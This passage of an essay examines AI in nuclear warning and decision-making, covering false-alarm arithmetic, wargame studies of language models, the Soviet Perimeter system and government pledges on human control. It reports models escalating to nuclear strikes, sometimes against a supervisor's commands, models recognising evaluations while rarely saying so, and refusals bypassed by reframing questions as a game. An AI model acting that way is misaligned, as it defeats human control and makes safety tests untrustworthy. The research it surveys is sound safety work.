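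AI may have contributed by speeding up targeting. Keating reports that Maven helped the military hit 1,000 targets on the first day, and people checking that many targets have less time for each. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old satellite images and staff cuts. Keating also cites the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, which reported that Israeli personnel in Gaza often served as a "rubber stamp" for a targeting system called Lavender, although the system was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. Nuclear warning officers handle far fewer decisions, so they are less likely to get into the habit of approving a machine's output without checking it. That habit matters more among the analysts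 whose work shapes what leaders believe in the days before an alert.

### What happens when false alarms become rarer

The most common argument for AI in early warning is that it would reduce false alarms. Whether fewer false alarms would reduce the risk of war depends on how people respond to the alarms that remain.

Suppose a sensor catches 99 per cent of attacks, the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million, and the sensor gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days there will be about one attack and 100 false alarms. When the alarm goes off, the chance that it is real is therefore 0.99 divided by 100.99, or about 1 per cent. Attacks are so rare that even a very accurate sensor's alarm is almost certainly false.

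Now suppose that better software cuts false alarms tenfold, to one day in 100,000. There will be about ten false alarms for each attack, so about 9 per cent of alarms will be real, and people will have good reason to take an alarm more seriously than before. The risk of a mistaken launch is the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that people act on one. With a tenth as many false alarms, the risk falls only if people become less than ten times as likely to act on one.

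One experiment suggests that leaders might react this strongly. James Bliss and colleagues (1995) gave 138 students alarms that were real 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were real. If leaders did that, they would act on 1 per cent of alarms with the old software and 9 per cent with the new. Almost all the benefit of the new software would disappear, since there would be about 0.90 mistaken launches over a million days, compared with 0.98 with the old software.

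Leaders probably don't behave like this. Responding to an alarm in a laboratory costs almost nothing, and a president might refuse to launch unless an attack seemed nearly certain. A president who waited until the odds passed 50 per cent would ignore a lone alarm in either case. But the odds also depend on how likely an attack was before the alarm went off. If the daily chance of an attack rises to one in a thousand during a severe crisis, the same sensors give very different results:

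| Situation | Daily chance of attack | Daily false-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period, old software | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Quiet period, new software | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Severe crisis, old software | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| Severe crisis, new software | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

In a severe crisis, people would already believe most alarms, so having fewer false alarms could hardly make them more trusting. Reducing false alarms tenfold would then reduce the risk almost tenfold. Better warning software would therefore help most when a false alarm is most dangerous.

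A second sensor would help in quiet periods too, as long as it stayed independent of the first. If a radar wrongly confirmed only one in a hundred false satellite alarms, false alarms supported by both sensors would be a hundred times rarer than those from the satellite alone. With the old software, an alarm that both sensors supported would be real about half the time.

The table also shows how a chatbot could affect a leader's belief that an alarm is real. Leaders estimate the daily chance of an attack from intelligence. Suppose that false reports convince a president in a quiet period that the chance is one in a thousand when it is really one in a million. The president would think an alarm from the old system was 91 per cent likely to be real, when the correct figure was 1 per cent. This could happen even if the president reasoned correctly and the warning software had not changed.

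Militaries could measure part of this problem. Airport security software inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to measure how many the screeners miss. Commanders could similarly add false warnings and wrong AI assessments to crew exercises, without announcing which exercises contained them, and record how often crews caught them and what evidence they used. They would have to keep the exercises separate from the live system, as the alarm of November 1979 showed.

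## What language models do in simulated nuclear crises

The harm from automation bias depends on how bad the machine's advice is. Nobody has observed a language model advising a president in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers test models in simulated ones. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) note in *Human vs. Machine* that long before these studies, when the US military first replaced human wargame players with computer models, play became more "rational" and nuclear use increased.

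### How a simulated crisis works

A researcher writes a briefing describing a country, its aims, its forces and the state of the crisis. The model receives the briefing with a list of permitted actions, writes out some reasoning and picks from the list. A program works out the consequences and adds them to the text, and the next turn begins. The actions are usually ranked from talks or concessions up to nuclear war, so that researchers can measure how far a model escalates.

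Research on language models in this setting began in earnest with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each run, one model played eight countries, named after colours, for 14 turns, each representing a day. A country could send messages and take up to three other actions a day from a list of 27. A second model summarised the consequences. The researchers wrote in the instructions that actions would have real-world effects and did not mention a simulation.

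Rivera and colleagues scored escalation by sorting the actions into six levels of severity and giving level *x* a score of 2^*x* − 4. A conciliatory step scores −2, a neutral one 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear strike 60. A country that took one conciliatory step, one posturing step and one nuclear strike in a day would score 62. The day's score is the average over the eight countries.

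All five models escalated to some degree, often in sudden jumps, even when the scenario began without a conflict. In that neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 over the two weeks. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. They made up about 7 per cent for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Its stated reason for one strike was "We have it! Let's use it."

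GPT-4-Base launched about 20 nuclear attacks per run and GPT-3.5 about one, yet GPT-3.5 had a slightly higher average escalation score (20.9 against 19.1) because it took many more non-nuclear hostile actions. An escalation score is therefore a poor measure of how readily a model uses nuclear weapons.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study with similar results for 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1. Better reasoning did not reduce the danger, and the models sometimes launched nuclear strikes in violation of a supervisor's commands.

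### Comparison with human experts

Those results would be less worrying if people behaved the same way in the same games. Lamparth and colleagues made the best comparison of people and models so far, with 214 national-security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a fictional crisis in which Chinese militia boats surrounded an American carrier group near Taiwan. They first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then learned that it had misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and had to plan a response. The game's options did not include nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating whole teams of experts.

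Overall, the models made much the same choices as the experts. For each of the 21 possible actions, Lamparth and colleagues checked whether a model chose it about as often as the human teams did. GPT-3.5 matched the teams on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models were less like the experts. The models were sometimes more restrained than people, as they were more likely to order crews to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets.

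The president's briefing listed three priorities: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. When Lamparth and colleagues included this list, GPT-3.5 became *more* likely to fire on the Chinese boats, possibly because it gave most weight to the priorities at the top.

The models were also bad at imitating particular people. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. The simulated experts rarely disagreed, even when instructed to.

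### The King's College tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on nuclear crises. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

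On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The ladder had 30 rungs, and the models saw the rungs' descriptions but not their numbers. Payne assigned 100 to all-out conventional war, 450 to a tactical nuclear strike on a military target, 850 to a threat to destroy cities and 1,000 to all-out nuclear war. The eight rungs below zero were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender.

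News reports focused on a figure of 95 per cent, which Payne's paper uses in two ways. In one passage it is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert. In another it is the share in which at least one side reached rung 450 or above, which Payne labels tactical use. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reported threats of nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios, while Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported a detonation in 20 of the 21 games. But rungs 850 and 950 are only threats, so a game in which one side threatened cities and nobody fired would still count as use, and at most 20 games could have included a detonation.

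The figure is also based on games rather than individual decisions. The models made about 650 choices in all. Payne found 28 at 450 or above that were followed by another turn, and there were some more on final turns. Most games reached nuclear use at some point, but it made up a small share of the models' choices.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and a model deliberately chose it only once. In most games, a random "accident" raised a model's action by one to three rungs. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a set of tactical strikes in another, and accidents turned both into attacks on cities. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, adds that both games ended immediately, so nobody saw how the model would have reacted to learning of the accident.

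### Deadlines and threats

The three models played very differently. Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but once it escalated to nuclear actions, it went further than it had announced more often than not. It threatened cities in many games but never chose all-out war. Gemini was erratic. It did what it had announced only half the time, and it made the only deliberate choice of all-out war.

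GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the scenario. It lost all four of its matches against the other models in games without a deadline, but won six of eight in games with one. It reached the tactical level in about one in six games without a deadline and in every game with one. When it played itself without a deadline, neither side went beyond a nuclear signal in 40 turns. Claude won all six of its matches without a deadline but only two of six with one, partly because it had come to predict restraint from GPT-5.2.

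Payne thinks that safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for nuclear use, which the certainty of losing could overcome. That would matter because a tester who tried only open-ended crises would have passed the model as safe. But the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended ones. In one of the four deadline scenarios, the player's government faced destruction, and in another, the player was told that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Running the same story with and without a deadline would be a simple way to separate them.

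Threats rarely worked. After a move at the nuclear-signalling level or higher, the opponent scaled back on the next turn only 25 per cent of the time. For explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", the figure was 27 per cent. These numbers are hard to interpret without the rate for turns without threats, since opponents might have scaled back even less often then. No model chose any of the eight concessions in any of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an accidental escalation had been an accident, although the instructions prompted models to consider doing so.

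### Rules that reward escalation

Much of this follows from how the game assigns victory. Each turn, the side that had acted higher on the ladder gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. On Payne's scale, announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" (125) ranks above all-out conventional war (100), so a side could gain ground against an invading army by making the announcement, while a side that made a concession lost ground. Threats against cities counted for much less until someone had used a tactical nuclear weapon, so a player whose threats were not working had a reason to use one.

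Like Payne's game, real crises sometimes reward the bolder side, but leaders who win this way also see their own people die and their allies leave, and they have to live in the country afterwards. A model that never conceded in the game may have been playing it well. The one deliberate all-out war came in the scenario where, according to the briefing, success "requires decisive nuclear action".

All three models played under the same rules, so the rules cannot explain the differences in their behavior. Payne's comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the overall level of escalation the study found, though 21 games is a small sample for either.

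In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a game in which AI players, acting as two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, got through several turns without a war, though there were nuclear demonstrations. This surprised League and Dawson, who had expected more escalation after reading the earlier studies, so they raised the stakes and gave one side tactical nuclear weapons. They are open about this, but it suggests a wider problem. If researchers keep adjusting calm scenarios until they escalate, published games will show more escalation than is typical of all the games run.

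### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to many models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asks models for recommendations instead of having them play a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation in a crisis and the rest concern arms control, another country's nuclear programme, or whether to build a bomb. Jensen and colleagues then varied the country that the model was advising and, for the crisis scenarios, added sentences that raised the pressure. They put each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

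In the crisis scenarios, each model chose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. No model recommended nuclear use in 2 per cent or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common. Nuclear threats and use together made up 8 per cent of answers from ERNIE and 23 per cent from GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended both no escalation (58 per cent) and nuclear use (1.9 per cent) more often than any other model, so averaging its answers would hide both extremes.

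Claude was among the less forceful models in the crisis scenarios, but it advised against cooperating on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Every model almost always advised against building nuclear weapons.

The models often gave different answers when given the same prompt again. All five runs produced the same answer on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) had already reported this kind of instability in non-nuclear crises, and that rewording a prompt could also change the decision.

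Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear options by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not significantly change it for the other five models. The country being advised had a larger effect. Averaged over the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the advice to North Korea, 20 per cent of the advice to Pakistan and 10 per cent of the advice to the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because these states have different nuclear policies. In a small follow-up, for example, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

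None of these figures has a human baseline. Experts might also recommend a nuclear threat in a tenth of such scenarios, or give answers that vary from one expert to another as much as a single model's answers vary.

### One model, three results

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision. Each model advises a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest for resources against a country without nuclear weapons. Launching always wins, the other country cannot retaliate, and the prompt does not mention civilians or ethics. In one version, the model's side is already winning and does not need to launch.

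GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version. It is the only model that all three of the 2026 studies tested, so it gives a rough idea of how far the design determines the result:

| Test | The model's task | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Play a leader for up to 40 turns | Tactical level in about 17% of games |
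| Payne, deadline | Play a leader who loses if behind at the deadline | Tactical level in 100% of games |
| Touchent | Advise on the last move of a game that a launch always wins | 93–100% of runs |

These rates measure different things, because a model has many chances to escalate in a game but only one when it answers a question. That difference cannot reasonably explain the gap between 2 per cent and 93 per cent. GPT-5.2 does not have a single rate of nuclear use that a better test would reveal.

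Touchent also found that small changes of wording could have very large effects. When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. When the English prompt was combined with an instruction to write out all its analysis in English, it launched in 93 per cent of runs. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it launched in 37 per cent. Moral language appeared more often in the Japanese reasoning, and even in English the model launched in only one of the 13 runs with such language, compared with 11 of the 17 without it. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about Hiroshima and its survivors may explain the difference between the languages. Models that launched nearly every time did not show the effect, so the choice of language seems to affect the decision only when it could already go either way.

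The newest models in these three studies are Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Their makers have since released stronger models, and the studies don't show whether those are more restrained.

### Playing a part and suspecting a test

Playing a leader is a different task from giving advice. Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and very willing to take risks, so a model that acts recklessly in that role may simply be following the description, as a novelist would. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. This is good evidence that the briefing didn't create the differences between models, but the briefing could still have made all of them more aggressive.

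Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic board game. An official who asked the same model directly might get no recommendation. But these refusals are a weak safeguard, because a staff officer could reframe the question just as easily, and a military might obtain a version of the model that does not refuse.

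Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. Researchers who rely on a model's written answers to detect this awareness will therefore miss most cases.

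In most safety tests, the concern is that a model will behave better if it recognises the test, which makes the results look too good. In a wargame, the error could go either way. A model might show restraint because it treats the scenario as a test of its ethics, or launch freely because it treats the scenario as fiction, and these studies do not show which error is larger. Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by telling the models that the consequences were real, but a newer model would probably still treat a scenario with eight countries named after colours as fictional.

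### Using a model as an adviser

Singer doubts that a leader would ask a model about a nuclear strike, but staff who prepare the options might. For them, the variation in a model's answers matters more than the average answer. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one answer out of ten. If ten officials each ask it the same question, the chance that at least one of them gets that recommendation is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. That official may not know that the others got something milder. Someone who already favours a threat can also keep asking until the model recommends one, then present its answer as independent support. Staff could reduce both problems by asking every question many times and reporting the whole spread of answers.

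The models' answers also depend on the options they are given. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice. On arms control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed conditional cooperation. A planner who offered only "cooperate" or "do not cooperate" would not have seen those proposals.

Models may be even more misleading when they simulate an adversary. The high rate of nuclear options for North Korea might reflect its real policy or what people have written about it in English. An analyst using such a model to predict North Korea's next move could not tell which, and might raise the estimated chance of an attack without good reason. The models that Lamparth and colleagues tested had the opposite fault of making pacifists and sociopaths behave alike.

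These rates apply only once a severe crisis is under way, usually one that the researchers wrote to make escalation tempting, so they are not probabilities of war. Estimating the probability of war would also require knowing how often such crises happen, how often a model's advice reaches the decision-maker, how often it changes the decision, and how the other side responds. Human wargames have the same limitation. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game helped turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation, though nobody took it to mean that nuclear war was certain.

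The European Leadership Network recommends experimental wargames for studying AI decision support. Researchers could give half of a large group of expert teams a model to consult, then compare how far each half escalated. They could then measure how much the model changes people's decisions, which they cannot do with simulations between models, though they still would not learn how likely a war is.

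## Whether governments would let machines decide on launch

Singer's argument that leaders will not give up the launch decision is least convincing when leaders expect to die before they can make it. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union planned for this by building a partly automatic system, and the United States did so by giving its officers launch authority in advance.

### Perimeter and its crew

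Soviet engineers began work on Perimeter in the 1970s, and the military put it into service in 1985. Outsiders learned of it in 1993 from Bruce Blair, an American researcher and former missile officer. The fullest account in English, David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), relies heavily on Valery Yarynich, a retired officer of the Soviet rocket forces who had worked on the system.

In this account, the leadership would switch Perimeter on during a crisis, authorizing retaliation in advance. Sensors then monitored Soviet territory for the flash, tremors and radiation of nuclear explosions, and the equipment checked whether the links to the general staff still worked. If there were explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these rockets flew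 over the country, they broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. In a test in November 1984, a command rocket sent its order and an intercontinental missile at another site took off.

The main dispute is whether Perimeter can launch without its crew. Hoffman writes that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, but some former Soviet officials told American interviewers in the early 1990s that the system could launch with nobody at the controls. Russian generals have since said that Perimeter is still in service. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the rocket forces, said that Russia had improved it but did not say what its crew now does. There is no public evidence that it uses machine learning.

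Even in Yarynich's version, the crew was a limited safeguard. The American officers who identified the 1979 alarm as false could telephone the radar sites. Perimeter's crew would take over only after losing contact with the general staff, so it would have to rely almost entirely on the sensors to work out what had happened. It would also know that its leaders had already approved retaliation. The crew could still refuse to launch, but nobody knows whether it would.

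Yarynich nevertheless thought Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, which a leader relying on launch on warning cannot do. If the warning was false, no warheads would land and Perimeter would not trigger a launch.

The system is also safer because it is normally off. Suppose its sensors and links would fail together, in a way that looked like an attack, once in 1,000 years of operation. Over thirty years of continuous use, the chance of such a failure would be about 3 per cent. If leaders switched it on for a total of thirty days, the chance would be less than one in 10,000, although sabotage and confusion make failures more likely in a crisis. A real explosion could also mislead the system. If terrorists destroyed central Moscow with a nuclear bomb, the sensors would detect the explosion and the links might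 fail, but neither would show who was responsible.

### American pre-delegation

By the end of 1959, President Eisenhower had authorised several senior commanders to order nuclear retaliation if an attack kept them from reaching the president. In January 1961 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned President Kennedy that a commander facing a large Soviet military action might start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left the arrangement in place, and President Johnson renewed it in 1964.

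Declassified records show that orders written in advance can fit events very badly. Until October 1968, standing instructions called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. They applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, or if China was not involved. President Johnson had them changed so that commanders could retaliate against the attacker alone and answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The authority commanders hold today is secret.

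The United States also had command rockets that could broadcast launch orders, from the 1960s until 1991, but people had to decide to fire them. Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control, says in ChinaTalk's 2026 podcast interview *Nukes and AI* that Russia automated because it did not trust its people to use the weapons, whereas the United States is confident that its officers would obey an order from the president. That explanation fits a fully automatic system better than the one Yarynich described, in which officers took the last step. A simpler explanation for Perimeter is that the Soviets feared losing their leadership in an attack. In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders believed that new American missiles in West Germany could reach Moscow within minutes.

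### The proposal for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, made a similar argument for the United States in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), an article for the online magazine War on the Rocks. They expected hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles to leave the country less time to respond before an attack hit. If it could not detect the attack, assess it, decide and send the order in that time, an enemy might hope to kill the president and cut the command links before anyone could respond. They therefore suggested an AI system that would detect an attack and direct the forces according to responses chosen in advance. They made the case again in 2024.

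Their proposal is more dangerous than Perimeter. Perimeter acts only after nuclear explosions, so a false missile warning cannot set it off. A system meant to respond before missiles arrive would have to act on the warning itself, so a false alarm could cause a launch.

Luke O'Brien replied in the same magazine that the idea should remain "a dead issue". Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, publicly rejected it within weeks, although he was one of the military's strongest supporters of AI. McGuire argues that the president would have a few very stressful minutes to decide, but that the United States has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders, so automation would add a lot of risk for little benefit. His case is stronger because an enemy that killed the president would still face American submarines and the officers who could take over command.

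This reply does not help a country with few weapons and one irreplaceable leader. A North Korean law of September 2022 provides for nuclear strikes "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The wording could equally well describe a machine or standing orders to officers, and standing orders would be much easier to arrange. Such a government could also bluff, because the threat deters an enemy that believes it whether or not the system exists. The Soviet Union gave up most of the deterrent benefit of Perimeter by keeping it secret.

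### What governments have promised

The promises about AI are recent. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, recommended limiting AI's role in decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire recalls that Pentagon officials found it strange when he suggested a similar promise at the White House that year.

Britain, France and the United States made their joint promise in July 2022, in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They repeated it in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a statement to the United Nations on behalf of all three. They commit themselves to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 also promised "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" the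 president's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapons employment". These are policies that a later government could withdraw.

In May 2024 the State Department's Paul Dean publicly asked China and Russia to make the same promise, as *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons* reports. China partly met this request on 16 November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, then a White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement. The two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting, which he considered a success by the standards of arms control talks with China.

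A month later, Congress set out a policy in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. It stated that however the military uses AI in nuclear deterrence, carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use should still require "positive human actions", a phrase the Federation of American Scientists quotes. The policy has the authority of an act of Congress, but it sets no test or penalty. Congress did not pass a stricter 2023 bill that would have barred federal money for any autonomous system that launched nuclear weapons without meaningful human control.

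### Votes at the United Nations

Mexico took the issue to the UN General Assembly in 2025. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved Mexico's resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Argentina, Burundi, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The ninth opponent was the Central African Republic (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

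In its 2025 resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, the UN General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding.

States could vote against the resolution without favouring automated launch. Britain, France and the United States repeated their own promise when they explained their opposition, and objected that the text gave too little weight to AI's benefits. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear states had done so among themselves, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore university. Pakistan complained that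 the text left out risks beyond the command system. The United States also objects to the UN's involvement, and in its *Explanation of vote* on a broader resolution about military AI, it promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier.

Later meetings achieved little. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) reports that the 2026 NPT review conference did not address the issue of AI and nuclear weapons. On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control, but all nine nuclear states boycotted the meeting, Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*.

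### Trump and Xi

The United States and China have continued to talk directly. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

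The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Without a text, neither government can hold the other to specific wording. The understanding Bessent described covers far more than nuclear weapons, but requiring humans to be "involved" is weaker than requiring human "control".

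| Commitment | What people must control | Does it cover information given to the leader? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Yes | Joint policy statement |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | The same, for the president's decisions | Yes | National policy |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Matching statements |
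| Section 1638, 2024 | Execution of the president's decisions | Not in the clause on human action | Statement of policy in US law |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes | Not binding |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 | Military decisions made with AI, according to Bessent | Unclear | No joint text |

### What "human control" leaves open

States broadly agree on human control but have not defined which actions it covers, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Some may mean a human in the loop, who has to approve an action, and others a human on the loop, who watches the machine and can stop it. The two differ most when communications fail, because a machine that needs approval will then do nothing, while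 one that needs only supervision may carry on.

China and the United States define nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) differently. Su and colleagues report that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications, while the American definition also covers the infrastructure for watching for threats, planning and directing forces. A promise about NC3 could therefore cover early-warning radars in the United States but not in China.

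The Biden–Xi sentence does not limit the use of AI in warning. The American and allied promises cover "informing" the leader, but a general who forwards a classifier's alert after a brief look could count as the human in the loop. McGuire calls it "profoundly wrong" to read the American policy as a ban on AI in nuclear command, and expects AI to help greatly with early warning. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes STRATCOM's commander as saying in March 2026 that "AI and ML [machine learning] are now integral" to the command's mission of analysing and interpreting data. The statement does not specify which nuclear tasks use them, but it makes the meaning of "informing" a practical question.

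Software that writes the president's options can also limit a decision without making it. Vaddi imagines AI advising that some targets matter little for the president's aims, or that earlier strikes have already destroyed them. The president would still choose, but from a list the software had shortened, and could not easily tell what was missing.

Targeting raises the question of how many decisions a person must make. In another of Vaddi's examples, a president approves an option to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and attack the mobile launchers. One human decision might cover hundreds of attacks. No American nuclear weapon works this way now. Vaddi reads "positive human actions" in Section 1638 as requiring a person at later steps too, such as a regional commander to whom the president had delegated the decision. McGuire would accept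 a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, but he thinks AI may well make many decisions once a nuclear war has begun, perhaps including some about nuclear use.

None of the promises sets a minimum time to decide. A president could satisfy the Biden–Xi statement with only ninety seconds, one AI-written assessment and one recommended option. The Nuclear Threat Initiative asks what human control means if events move so fast that leaders have to rely on AI to keep up. A promise to wait until a second kind of sensor confirms an attack, or until the first explosion, would protect the decision better than a promise that a human will make it.

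### Fail-safe reviews and tests

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to carry out periodic fail-safe reviews, in which independent experts look for ways that nuclear systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States held one at the end of the Cold War under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN. It helped persuade the navy to add coded locks to its submarines. Until then, crews had been physically able to launch without a code from outside. A government can hold such a review without a treaty or its rivals' consent, and can keep the findings secret.

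AI makes these reviews harder. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment mostly behaved as its designers intended and that tests would show whether it worked. A learned model may behave differently after an update, so a review every ten years would soon be out of date. The Nuclear Threat Initiative also expects AI used in intelligence agencies and commercial software to influence nuclear decisions, so reviewers would have to trace information back to those sources.

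Testing standards would let militaries measure "human control". The Federation of American Scientists proposes testing how often models invent information, attacking the systems as an enemy would, and studying them with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. The operator studies matter most, because people in the automation-bias experiments so often accepted wrong advice. A military could then require, for example, that crews reject at least 99 of every 100 false warnings.

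Showing that crews meet such a standard takes many tests. If crews reject about 300 false warnings in a row, their commanders can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below one in 100. To show a rate below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 tests without a mistake. These figures would apply only to the kinds of false warning the testers had thought of, and only if crews behaved in the tests as they would in a real alert.

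Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear states first identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising, then agree on principles for safety, testing and accountability. They recommend small goals that states could reach soon. One might be a shared list of steps that always need a person, such as judging that an attack is real, choosing the response and sending the order. Even an incomplete list would show governments where their definitions differ.

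### Whether anyone could check

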